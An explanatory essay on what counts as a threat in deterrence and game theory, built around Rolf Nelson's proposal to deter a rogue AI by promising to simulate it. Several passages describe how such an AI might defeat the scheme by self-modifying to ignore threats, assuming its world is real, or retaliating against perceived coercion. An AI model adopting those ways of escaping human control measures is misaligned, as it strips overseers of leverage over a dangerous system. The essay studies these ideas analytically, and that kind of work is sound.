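# What counts as a threat in deterrence, and whether simulating an agent can deter it

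## A proposal to deter an AI by simulating it, and the question it raised

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by giving them reason to expect a penalty for it. Governments use it to prevent invasion and theft. The theory developed largely during the Cold War, around nuclear weapons, and borrows many of its tools from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A recurring problem is that punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off and comes too late to prevent the act. A target who notices this may doubt that the punishment will follow, which makes the threat less effective.

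In 2007 Rolf Nelson asked how people could deter a machine that nobody had built yet and that would be far too powerful to punish once it existed. He proposed promising to simulate the machine, so that the real one could never be sure it was not the simulation. Critics replied that a rational machine would first make itself unable to respond to threats. That reply works only if Nelson's simulation is a threat, which is not obvious, because game theorists, deterrence theorists, philosophers and decision theorists mean different things by the word.

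### Nelson's proposal

Nelson described the idea in a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its consequences. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi says this is the first mention he knows of and that the idea reappears in the book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

The message describes a simplified scenario with only two possible futures. In the first, somebody invents a strong friendly AI in 2040, and all is well. In the second, somebody accidentally releases a strong rogue AI in the same year. Its only goal is to carry out a certain calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware. It isn't hostile to people, but it treats their deaths as a minor side effect.

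Nelson then ruled out prevention by stipulating that nothing anyone does between 2007 and 2040 can make the first future more likely or the second less likely. He called the remaining question the AI Deterrence problem: what can a person in 2007, who will still be alive well after 2040, do to stop the rogue AI from destroying mankind? His first answer, offered as a proof of concept, was a public promise that works as follows.

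1. In 2007 the person announces, loudly and credibly, what they will do if the friendly AI arrives.
2. If it does arrive, they wait until things have settled down, say until 2050, and ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed. The copy gets the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the rogue AI would have had, so it has no reliable way to tell that it is a copy.
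3. The copy runs up to the point where it believes that it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
4. If the copy goes ahead, the person pulls the plug and the copy never calculates C. If it repents, rewrites its code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, it may finish.

In the other future, the real rogue AI has read the internet and so knows about the promise. The copy would observe everything it observes, so it cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Destroying mankind would do it no harm and would help the calculation if it is the original, but would mean that C never gets done if it is the copy. Nelson claimed only that the AI may therefore hold back, and he thought the outcome would probably depend on the AI's implicit philosophical beliefs about probability.

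Under this proposal, nobody ever punishes the real rogue AI. In the future where it exists, there is no friendly AI to run the copy, and the person who made the promise is at the rogue AI's mercy. The friendly AI punishes only the copy, which exists only because someone kept the promise, and it does so only in the future where humanity was safe anyway.

It also matters that the AI's goal is a calculation. In a 2010 discussion of the proposal on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one commenter objected that many hostile AIs would have goals that a simulation cannot serve. An AI that wants paperclips might not count simulated ones. It could then reason that nothing it does matters if it is in a simulation, and that it may safely proceed if it is not. The digits of C are the same whether or not the machine computing them is simulated, so an AI that wants them has something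 to lose in either case. Another commenter agreed with the objection and concluded that the AI must also be satiable, with a finite task to complete and no desire for ever more of something.

### How much doubt the proposal needs

Nelson kept a blog about the idea, and its last entry of 2007 was *Adam Elga on deterrence*. In an October draft on the blog, he assigned numbers to the machine's choice. The machine is a version of AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of a reward-seeking agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Two programmers, Alice and Bob, toss a coin for the right to build an AI. Alice would build a friendly AI, while Bob would try to but build AIXI by mistake. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will create the AIXI that Bob would have built and feed it the same observations. An AIXI with the same inputs will therefore exist whoever wins, and it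 must make the same decision in both cases.

If this AIXI is real and takes over the world without regard for anyone, it gets a reward that Nelson sets at 1. If it does the same in the simulation, the friendly AI shuts it off and it gets 0. It can also take over but leave people reasonable autonomy, which Nelson calls "Grudgingly Friendly" and values at 0.999 in either case. If the AIXI assigns probability *p* to being in the simulation, ruthlessness has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, so grudging friendliness is better whenever *p* is greater than 0.001.

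The argument therefore requires only slight doubt on the machine's part, because the machine gives up so little by behaving decently. This depends heavily on the 0.999, which is an assumption. Whether the machine should have even that much doubt is a question about self-locating belief, or belief about which of several indistinguishable agents one is. In the draft, Nelson also wrote that the humans have a "first-mover" advantage, a phrase critics later took up. He meant that the humans can make their announcement before the machine exists, and the machine has to take it as given.

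### Leaving the terms to a later AI

The bargain over C was only an example, and Nelson doubted that people in 2007 would find the best one. Both AIs in his story are smarter than the humans, so he suggested leaving the hard thinking to them. In his second proposal, a person makes a "second-order" promise. If the friendly AI arrives, the person will ask it in 2050 which of all the concrete promises somebody could have made in 2007 would have been most effective at turning a rogue AI friendly. The person will then act as if they had made that promise. Nelson worried that the friendly AI might quietly refuse to cooperate, so he also promised to keep that chance as small as he could.

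A later version on his blog, the "Open Promise" of November 2007, limited what the friendly AI could choose. Keeping the promise must require no action before advanced AI arrives. After that, keeping it may use no more than about one part in 100,000 of the resources then available, and nobody can be required to do anything that they or their society consider blatantly unethical. The promise must also improve humanity's prospects by at least one part in 100,000. Nelson's example is reducing the chance of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. If no promise meets these conditions, nobody is obliged to do anything.

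The second-order promise makes the arrangement harder to classify as a promise or a threat. With no fixed text to read, the rogue AI of 2040 has to work out what a friendly AI would have picked, which could be mostly reward, mostly punishment or a mixture. In his first message, Nelson introduced the announcement as a promise, but a few lines later he wrote that his "threat" may deter the rogue AI.

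### Nelson's own doubts

In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson called the plan a possible last line of defence. He thought its chance of working was small, but worth taking given the stakes. He also listed what could make an AI "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. Its builders might program in an axiom that its world is real, or such an axiom might evolve because it is useful. It might create many simulated copies of itself. Finally, it might have an explicit goal of never letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment, even when giving way would serve its other goals.

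For the first four items, Nelson said the AI would be behaving irrationally, in the sense that AIs in its position would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. He did not say this about the refusal to be manipulated. In a comment under the post, Michael Vassar suggested that people might be incapable of the commitment needed to run the simulation once a friendly AI had made them safe.

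*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) raises both worries again. Nelson wrote that an AI might regard this kind of deterrence as "coercion" and, as a matter of policy, ignore it or retaliate. He also described a "credibility gap", in which people, once safe, lack the desire to follow through or do only something trivial to fulfill a vague promise. This second worry is an old problem in deterrence theory. It applies here because by 2050 shutting down the copy can no longer save anyone, and running the copy at all uses resources.

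### The exchange of May 2010

In May 2010 a commenter on LessWrong argued that Nelson's scheme fails for "Schellingian reasons", referring to Thomas Schelling, the American economist who showed how a party to a conflict can gain by limiting its own options. According to the commenter, the rogue AI has an incentive to modify itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it does not understand such threats. A faithful simulation of the AI would include this change, so the simulated AI would be unable to understand the threat by the time it arrived. The humans would therefore lose the first-mover advantage, because the AI would have moved first inside their own simulation.

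One reply accepted the conclusion on two conditions. Deterrence of this kind must fail, the respondent agreed, if

- every AI modifies itself to ignore threats from every agent, even from agents that it considers irrational, and
- every deterrence simulation counts as a threat.

The respondent then asked why anyone should believe either condition, and whether the first commenter had a concrete definition of "threat" in mind.

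The reply identifies the gap in the objection, which succeeds only if both conditions hold. If some AIs don't modify themselves, a simulation might still deter those. If some simulations are not threats, an AI could ignore every threat and still respond to a simulation. Whether the first condition is plausible depends on what an AI would gain by modifying itself, which depends on who can commit first. The second condition depends on how "threat" is defined, and it has to be settled first because an AI can't ignore threats without some way to recognise them. If it ignored every statement of the form "if you do this, something bad will happen", it would also ignore a warning that a bridge ahead has collapsed. If its test were too narrow, it would not recognise Nelson's simulation as a threat.

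Another LessWrong discussion shows how hard it is to define a threat. One participant admitted to having no formal way to distinguish blackmail from other kinds of bargaining. Another suspected that this is hard because people want a definition which implies that resisting blackmail is rational, and there may be no such definition. The suspicion is fair, because if "threat" means "a proposal that a rational agent ignores", then rational agents ignore threats by definition, and we learn nothing about simulations. A useful definition has to identify threats by some other feature, so that we can then ask whether an agent does better by ignoring them.

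### The base game

A small example lets us compare definitions without involving copies and nanobots. In game theory, a *game* is a description of who can choose what, in which order, and how well each player does as a result. *Payoffs* are the numbers that record how well each player does. A higher number means an outcome the player prefers, and each number already includes everything the player cares about, including spite and pity.

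The base game has two players, a target and a threatener. The threatener wants something from the target and has announced a penalty for refusal. The target moves first. If it complies, the game ends. If it defies, the threatener either punishes or relents. For example, the target could be a customer who owes a supplier money. If the customer refuses to pay, the supplier can either sue or write off the debt. The table gives the payoffs for the base game and for a variant that differs in one number.

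| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff, base game | Threatener's payoff, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Target defies, threatener relents | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Target defies, threatener punishes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the base game, the lawsuit costs the supplier more than it brings in. If the customer refuses to pay, the supplier gets 0 from suing and 1 from writing off the debt, so it writes off the debt. The customer can foresee this, so it expects 2 from paying and 4 from refusing, and it refuses. The supplier ends up with 1, even though the customer heard it announce a lawsuit. Game theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, backward induction.

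A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face, including situations that never come up. The threatener in the base game can choose between two policies, "punish if the target defies" and "relent if the target defies". Suppose it chooses the first and the target complies. Neither player can then gain by changing policy alone. The target would drop from 2 to 0, and the threatener would get 4 either way, because the target never defies. A pair of policies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is a bluff, because the threatener would not want to carry it out if the target defied.

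In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard that excludes such bluffs. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, each player's action is best for that player at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In the base game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the target defies and the threatener relents.

### What a commitment changes

A *commitment* is a step that fixes a player's later action. For example, the supplier might sign a contract that hands all unpaid bills to a firm that always sues. If the customer knows about the contract before deciding, the customer compares 2 for paying with 0 for refusing, and pays. The supplier gets 4 instead of 1 because it gave up the option to relent.

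The contract works only if the customer knows about it before deciding. Otherwise the customer refuses as before, the firm sues, and the supplier ends with 0, which is worse than if it had never signed. Nelson therefore wanted his promise to be credible and widely publicized, and he relied on the rogue AI having read about it online.

The target does not need to be certain of punishment, either. If it thinks that punishment will follow defiance with probability *q*, defiance is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) on average and compliance is worth 2, so it complies when *q* is greater than one half. Nelson's AIXI needed a probability of only one in a thousand because it gave up so little by behaving well, whereas the target here gives up half of what it could have had.

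The target can also commit. If a customer could make payment impossible, and show this to the supplier before the supplier signed anything, the supplier would have a choice between 1 and 0. The first commenter of 2010 expected the rogue AI to do something like this.

### The variant

If the lawsuit instead recovers somewhat more than it costs, and nothing else changes, the supplier gets 2 for suing after a refusal and 1 for writing off the debt, so it sues. The customer foresees this and pays, because it gets 2 for paying and 0 if it is sued. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the variant, and it requires no contract or other commitment.

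To a bystander, the variant looks the same as the base game with a commitment. In both, the threatener announces that it will punish defiance, the target believes it and complies, and the payoffs are 2 and 4. But if the target defied, the threatener in the base game would regret its commitment, while the threatener in the variant would punish for its own benefit. The announcement in the variant only tells the target what would happen anyway, which many people would call a warning. Yet the threatener in the variant still prefers payment to a lawsuit, by 4 to 2, and the customer who receives the letter may feel just as threatened.

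Nelson's scheme loosely fits this frame. The rogue AI is the target, and it complies if it calculates C without harming anyone. The person who makes the promise is the threatener, and shutting down the copy is the punishment. The base game leaves out the reward that Nelson also promised and the AI's uncertainty about which world it is in. It keeps the announcement, and whether that announcement counts as a threat was the central question in the 2010 exchange.

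Four definitions of a threat follow, each applied to both the base game and the variant. Under the first, a threat is a commitment to do something one would rather not do when the time comes. The second requires a move that the threatener would carry out. Under the third, a proposal is a threat if it leaves the target worse off than some baseline. The fourth depends on whether anyone would have made the proposal to a target known to refuse.

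## Threats as commitments to act against one's own interest

Game theorists began writing about threats in the 1950s. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations "in which threats can play a role". On his account, A threatens B by convincing B that A will take a certain action unless B does as A demands. Something must compel A to follow through if B refuses, because A would generally not want to take the action for its own sake.

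Thomas Schelling, the economist whom the LessWrong commenter invoked in 2010, also centres his definition of a threat on this conflict inside the threatener. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he writes that a threatener asserts that he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred", and that the other party's behaviour determines whether it occurs. His examples include calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages and answering a small military encroachment with massive retaliation. The union doesn't want to strike, either before or after the employer refuses. But if the threat is likely to work, the union does want to commit itself to striking if refused, because the threat can win the raise without a strike.

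### Threats and warnings

Under this definition, a commitment to punish defiance is a threat if the threatener would get more from relenting than from punishing. In the base game, the threatener gets 0 from punishing and 1 from relenting, so its commitment is a threat. In the variant, it gets 2 from punishing and 1 from relenting, so it would punish even without a commitment, and its announcement is a warning. The target's payoffs are the same in both games and don't affect the classification.

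Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases like the variant, although he knew that people often call them threats too. Someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is usually giving a warning, because they would want to call, but if they say they will shoot, they are probably making a threat. A warning gives the other party true information, which can benefit both sides. If the customer in the variant wrongly believed that lawsuits lose money, it would refuse to pay and get 0, and the supplier would get 2. A convincing letter raises the customer's payoff to 2 and the supplier's to 4.

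Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so under this definition a kidnapper who would enjoy killing the hostage is only giving a warning when he demands a ransom. A reluctant kidnapper who makes the same demand is making a threat. Most people would say both are threatening the family, and the family would gain little from knowing the difference.

Whether something counts as a threat also depends on when the payoffs are measured. Suppose the supplier in the base game deposits a bond worth 3, which it forfeits if it ever writes off a debt. Relenting is now worth 1 − 3 = −2 and suing is still worth 0, so when the supplier tells the customer it will sue, it is truthfully describing what it now wants to do. Schelling wrote that in such a case the act of commitment changes the incentives, and the message that follows is in effect a warning. To recognise the bond and the message together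 as a threat, we have to use the payoffs from before the bond. An agent that wanted to ignore threats in this sense but still listen to warnings would therefore need to know how the other party came to have its present incentives.

A threat can work however much the punishment would hurt the threatener. Schelling disagreed with R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) held that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than its maker. In his example, if someone at breakfast has truly arranged to blow his brains out on your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast, you will probably hand it over. Likewise, if we changed the threatener's payoff for punishing in the base game from 0 to −100, a target that was certain of punishment would still comply, because it would still get 2 for complying and 0 for refusing.

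### Nash's threat game

Nash wanted to predict the bargain that two people will reach when each can harm the other. His model has four stages.

1. Each player chooses a threat, which it will have to carry out if they fail to agree.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each player demands a payoff without knowing the other's demand.
4. If some agreement can satisfy both demands, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

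Nash called this "actually a two move game" because the players make choices only in stages 1 and 3 (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). The threats determine what each player gets if talks fail. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over those payoffs.

We can apply this to the base game by letting the customer and the supplier agree on a lottery between full payment and a write-off. Suppose the customer threatens to refuse payment and the supplier threatens to sue, so that both get 0 if talks fail. If they agree that the customer will pay with probability *s*, the customer gets 4 − 2*s* on average and the supplier gets 1 + 3*s*. The product of these is largest when *s* is 5/6, which gives the customer about 2.33 and the supplier 3.5. If the supplier threatened only to write off the debt, the customer would get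 4 without any agreement and would accept nothing less, so the supplier would get 1. The supplier therefore gains 2.5 by threatening a lawsuit it would rather not bring.

The supplier does less well here than in the base game, where a commitment to sue gave it a payoff of 4. In a footnote, Schelling distinguished Nash's kind of threat from his own. Nash's threatener shifts the point from which the two sides bargain but doesn't insist on a particular outcome, so both sides can escape their threats by reaching any agreement. Schelling's threatener commits itself to punishing the other side for anything less than what it demanded.

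The exact split in Nash's solution is open to doubt. The demand stage usually has infinitely many equilibria, because whenever the two demands exactly use up what is available, neither player gains by changing its demand alone. Nash chose among them by blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands, then finding the equilibrium that remained as the blur shrank to zero. Luce and Raiffa found the argument ingenious but didn't see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel showed that blurring the line differently can select any other efficient division in which both players gain. The figures of 2.33 and 3.5 therefore depend on the symmetry that Nash built into his method.

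Nash also assumed that players have to carry out their threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) applied similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found enforcement much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game. A single encounter still requires an explanation of what would make the threatener carry out its threat.

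### Ways to make a commitment

Schelling collected many ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be against the threatener's own interest. The most direct is to make it impossible to back down. If a driver has sped up so much that he can't stop, only the other driver can prevent the crash. A government can station a small force where the troops could not escape an invasion, which makes it harder for the government to stay out of the war.

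A threatener can also keep the option of relenting but make it worse for themselves. Someone who threatens in public stakes their reputation, and a union negotiating with many employers can point out that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others. In the base game, the supplier does better by 1 if it relents than if it sues, so it must stand to lose more than 1 by relenting for suing to become the better choice. The customer will still refuse to pay if it thinks the supplier's reputation is worth only half a point.

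Another method is to let somebody else decide whether to carry out the threat. A creditor can give its unpaid bills to an agent whose income depends on suing, as the supplier did in the first section. Schelling also mentioned handing prisoners over to sadistic guards, and the proposal to give nuclear weapons to European governments, which might be more willing than the United States to use them in some crises. The agent may be quite willing to act. In this terminology, a sadist who tells prisoners what he will do to them is giving a warning, but the authority that hired him for his cruelty has made a threat.

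These arrangements must still bind the supplier after the customer refuses. By then the threat has failed, and both sides would prefer to cancel it, since the customer would get 4 instead of 0 and the supplier 1 instead of 0. If the supplier can buy its way out of the contract with the collection firm for less than 1, a customer who knows this has no reason to pay. The contract therefore has to rule out a later deal that everyone would prefer.

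The target can also take precautions, such as acting before the threat arrives, committing itself to defiance, or becoming impossible to reach. It can also convince the threatener that it is too stubborn to respond or unable to understand. The rogue AI in the 2010 objection would use this last method by modifying itself. Schelling says these defences must come before the threatener commits. If the target shows its stubbornness afterwards, it gets the punishment, and both players in the base game end up with 0.

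### Threatening a chance of punishment

The threatener doesn't have to make punishment certain. Schelling worked out how likely it must be, using a scale on which the target gets 0 for complying, 1 for defying without punishment and −*X* for defying and suffering it. If punishment follows defiance with probability *π*, defiance is worth (1 − *π*) − *πX* on average. This is less than 0, and so worse than complying, when

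*π* > 1/(1 + *X*).

Compared with complying, the target in the base game gains 2 if it defies successfully and loses 2 if the threatener punishes it. On Schelling's scale *X* is therefore 1, and the threshold is one half, as in the first section. At exactly one half the target is indifferent, so the threatener needs slightly more. A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. If punishment left the target with −4 instead of 0, *X* would be 3 and a probability just over one quarter would be enough. Nelson's AIXI had 0.001 to gain from ruthlessness and 0.999 to lose, so *X* was 999 and the threshold was one in a thousand.

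If the threat always succeeded, the threatener would have no reason to reduce the probability of punishment, because it would never have to punish anyone. But threats can fail, for example because the message gets lost or the target wants something the threatener didn't foresee. Suppose the target in the base game will defy with probability *P* whatever the threatener does. If the threatener commits to certain punishment, it gets 4(1 − *P*) on average. If it commits to punishing with probability just over one half, it gets about 4(1 − *P*) + *P*/2, because after a failure it relents about half the time. Without a threat it gets 1. When *P* is 0.8, these payoffs are 0.8, 1.2 and 1, so the threatener should make the milder threat but not the certain one.

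This calculation assumes that *P* stays the same regardless of how likely punishment is. Schelling called the assumption somewhat special and illustrated it with burglars. If some burglars steal for money and respond to the threat, while others steal for fun and respond to nothing, a higher chance of conviction won't change how many ignore the threat. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how strongly they respond, a higher chance will deter more of them, which weakens the case for the milder threat.

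Committing to a probability is also hard. A threatener who says it *may* punish admits it still has a choice, and in the base game it would choose to relent every time. Schelling's solution was to let something outside the threatener's control decide, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He argued that a crisis between nuclear powers puts both sides on alert and makes accidental war more likely. A government that starts a crisis therefore risks war even if its opponent would never deliberately attack. Threatening to fight a limited war works partly the same way, because a limited war may escalate out of control.

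In a smaller example of his, a driver whose passenger has pulled a gun speeds up until a fatal accident becomes a real possibility, and says he won't slow down until the passenger throws the gun out the window. If the car were safe below a certain speed and sure to crash above it, the driver could do nothing useful with the accelerator. He needs a speed at which they will probably survive but might not. He also has to start carrying out the threat to make it, so the car might crash before the passenger can comply.

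### The promise that goes with a threat

A passenger who expects a crash even after giving up the gun has little reason to give it up. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), a short essay on international relations, the game theorist Roger Myerson argued that a threat deters only when its maker also credibly promises to respond better to good behaviour. The threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one.

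We can add this to the base game by supposing that the supplier might sue even a customer who has paid, and that a lawsuit always costs the customer 4. Let *q* be the probability of a lawsuit after refusal and *r* the probability after payment. Paying is then worth 2 − 4*r*, and refusing is worth 4 − 4*q*. The customer pays only if *q* − *r* is greater than one half. If *r* is 20%, for example, *q* must be above 70%. If *r* is 50% or more, even a certain lawsuit after refusal won't make the customer pay.

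In the original base game, *r* is 0 because the game ends once the target complies, leaving the threatener no chance to break its word. Schelling gave an example in which the threatener could break its word and would like to. Each cell of the table lists the target's payoff first.

| | Target complies | Target defies |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener holds back | 4, 4 | 5, 2 |
| Threatener punishes | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

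Suppose the threatener commits only to punishing defiance. The target expects 1 if it defies. It expects 0 if it complies, because the threatener would then get 5 by punishing it and only 4 by holding back. So the target defies. If the threatener also commits to holding back after compliance, the target expects 4 for complying and 1 for defying, so it complies. The threatener gets 4, compared with 2 if it had made no commitment. For the same reason, governments that want spies to come forward have to offer them immunity as well as threaten to hunt them down.

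Threats are therefore hard to separate completely from promises. Schelling considered defining a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes, but preferred to define it as one that the other party can enforce or release. In the end, he treated threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, committing oneself to responses that depend on what the other side does. A promise still differs in that it burdens its maker when it works, because the maker has to provide the reward, while a threat burdens its maker when it fails and has to be carried out. Promising an unnecessarily large reward therefore wastes money, but threatening an unnecessarily large punishment adds no burden if the target believes the threat and complies.

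Myerson thought that a weak country may find it harder to persuade others that it will fight, while a very powerful one may find it harder to persuade them that it won't attack if they do as it asks. He also thought that people confuse conditional punishment with unpredictability. If a country seems equally likely to attack whatever others do, it gives them no reason to behave well. A threat can still leave something to chance, provided that the other side's behaviour clearly changes the odds.

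### Whether resolve alone can be rational

Suppose the supplier in the base game has no contract, bond or agent. It sincerely intends to sue if the customer refuses to pay, and the customer can somehow tell. This would be enough to get the bill paid. But the supplier knows that after a refusal it would do better to drop the matter, so it is unclear whether a rational supplier could have the intention at all. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence face the same problem. Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds when the time comes.

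The problem also has a moral version. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, holds that a military commander may be permitted to threaten disproportionate retaliation even though he would not ordinarily be permitted to carry it out. Gregory Kavka had described both versions in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible wrong only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people, but who would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate if the wrong occurred anyway. Forming the intention seems right because it will probably save everyone, but acting on it would be wrong.

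Kavka answered that a rational and good person can be unable to form an intention even when it is worth having. *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) later made the point with a story that doesn't involve war or morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, which will be in your account before the time comes to drink. You would love to have the intention, but you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that you therefore can't intend to drink. On his view, people form intentions in response to reasons for the act itself, and a prize for having the intention is not such a reason.

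The supplier is in a similar position. It would benefit from intending to sue, but after a refusal it would face a choice between payoffs of 0 and 1, whatever it had planned earlier. Selten's standard of subgame perfection also rules out the plan to sue, because it excludes plans whose later steps a player would not want to take. Kavka thought that people in this position may have reason to turn themselves into the kind of person who would retaliate, even if that makes them less rational or less good.

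The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that an agent should assess the intention and the act together. Before forming the intention, the agent compares the benefit of deterring the target with the cost of retaliating if deterrence fails, each weighted by its probability. If the customer would defy a determined supplier only one time in ten, the intention to sue is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 1 for a supplier known to relent. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to form the intention and to carry it out after a refusal. The supplier already counted the cost of the lawsuit when it formed the intention, so reconsidering would count that cost twice.

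Kavka and Gauthier could both accept that suppliers who carry out their threats do better on average in this example. Kavka would say that this makes it rational to *become* such a supplier, but that the lawsuit itself is still irrational. Gauthier found it implausible that a fully rational agent should have reason to become less rational. The difficulty for his argument is that the supplier must sue when it knows that suing can no longer achieve anything. They disagree about whether rationality applies to each choice as it comes up or to the whole plan. This disagreement doesn't affect the supplier with the collection contract, because that supplier has no choice left to make.

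Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that a plan must leave the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. People who keep a promise after receiving the other side's help can usually pass this test, because they gained more from the help than they lose by keeping the promise. A supplier whose threat has failed can't pass it, because suing leaves the supplier with 0, and it would have had 1 if it had never made the threat. Gauthier still allowed that carrying out a failed threat might be rational as part of a general policy that leaves the agent better off overall. A supplier with many customers might have such a policy. If one in ten customers refuses regardless of the threat, and the supplier sues each of them, it still averages 3.6 per customer, compared with 1 if it never makes threats.

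## Threats as moves the threatener would in fact carry out

Many game theorists and some deterrence theorists hold that a threat can deter only if its maker would want to carry it out when the time came. By this standard, the supplier in the base game can't deter by merely announcing that it will sue, because it would rather write off the debt than sue.

An obvious reply is that the supplier has other customers, and suing a few of them may lead the rest to pay. Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection, later devised a game in which this reasoning fails under that concept, even though it seems clearly right.

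### Selten's chain store

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Selten imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor doesn't open a shop, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the competitor opens one, the chain can share the market, in which case both get 2, or start a price war, in which case both get 0.

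The game in each town is the base game with slightly different payoffs. The competitor's payoffs are half the target's, so the competitor, like the target, should stay out only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one half.

Backward induction starts in the twentieth town. The chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor, foreseeing this, enters whatever the chain did before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain shares there as well, and the nineteenth competitor also enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

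Selten accepted the induction as correct game theory but thought well-informed players would disobey it. A price war costs the chain 2, while each competitor who stays out is worth an extra 3. A chain that fights the first three entrants, scares off the next fourteen and shares with the last three earns 76. Selten explained the disobedience by proposing that people make decisions at several levels of rationality, so they can understand the rational solution without acting on it.

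Trockel (1986) called the credibility of threats the crucial point in the debate about monopolists who threaten potential entrants. Suppose the chain has just fought three price wars. By backward induction, the fourth competitor should still conclude that the chain will share from now on. Robert Rosenthal argued that players should instead assign subjective probabilities to all later moves and reason backwards using those. A competitor who has watched three price wars may well put the chance of a fourth above one half. Compared with sharing, a price war lowers the chain's payoff by 2, and a competitor staying out raises it by 3. The chain therefore gains from a price war if it adds more than two thirds to the probability that one later competitor stays out.

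David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) showed that the chain can still deter competitors if they are slightly unsure of its payoffs. Suppose the chain has a small probability *p* of being "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. The last competitor stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain is strong is above one half. In the town before that, a weak chain can gain by imitating a strong one, but if it always did so, the last competitor would learn nothing from a price war. In equilibrium, a weak chain fights just often enough that, after a price war, the last competitor thinks the chain is equally likely to be strong or weak. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a price war in the earlier town is then 2*p*, so the competitor there stays out if *p* is above one quarter. Each further town halves the threshold. With 20 towns, the first competitor stays out if it thinks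 the probability that the chain is strong is above about one in a million.

The weak chain in this model still does only what it prefers at each point, taking into account the profits it expects in later towns. Its price wars work because another kind of chain would fight even without later profits to protect. In the last town, where reputation is worth nothing, a weak chain shares the market as before.

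### Perfect deterrence theory

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour applied Selten's standard to war. They named the result perfect deterrence theory, after subgame perfection and its counterpart for games in which players are unsure of each other's preferences.

Earlier theorists often modelled a nuclear crisis as the game of Chicken, in which two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and both fare worst if both defect. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* points out that peace isn't an equilibrium of that game, because each state would rather defect if it expects the other to cooperate. To explain why the superpowers never fought, these theorists had to assume that governments were rational when others deterred them but irrational when they themselves threatened mutual destruction.

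Perfect deterrence theory doesn't fix the players' preferences in advance. Whether a threat works depends partly on two properties:

- A threat is *credible* if its maker would rather carry it out than give in.
- A threat is *capable* if it hurts, meaning that the threatened player prefers the status quo to acting and suffering the penalty.

If we treat compliance as the status quo, the threat of a lawsuit in the base game is capable, because the lawsuit would leave the customer with 0 instead of 2, but it is not credible. In the variant, the threat is both capable and credible.

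Together, these properties limit how severe a useful punishment can be. Suppose the supplier in the variant can choose how harsh a lawsuit to bring, and each extra point of harm to the customer lowers the supplier's payoff by half a point. A lawsuit that leaves the customer with −2 instead of 0 gives the supplier 1, the same as writing off the debt. Anything harsher isn't credible, and anything that leaves the customer with 2 or more isn't capable. A supplier with one of Schelling's commitments has no such upper limit. For similar reasons, Zagare favours a nuclear arsenal just large enough to hurt an attacker and opposes "overkill", since a threat can become too damaging to carry out for anyone to believe it.

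Zagare's main example has three moves. A Challenger decides whether to demand a change to the status quo. If it does, a Defender either concedes or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger either backs down or holds firm, which leads to conflict. The table shows three versions of the game. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Challenger's ranking first.

| Version | Status quo | Defender concedes | Challenger backs down | Conflict | Result of rational play |
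|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's threat is credible but not capable | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Conflict |
| Neither side's threat is credible | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Status quo |
| Only Challenger's threat is credible | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Defender concedes |

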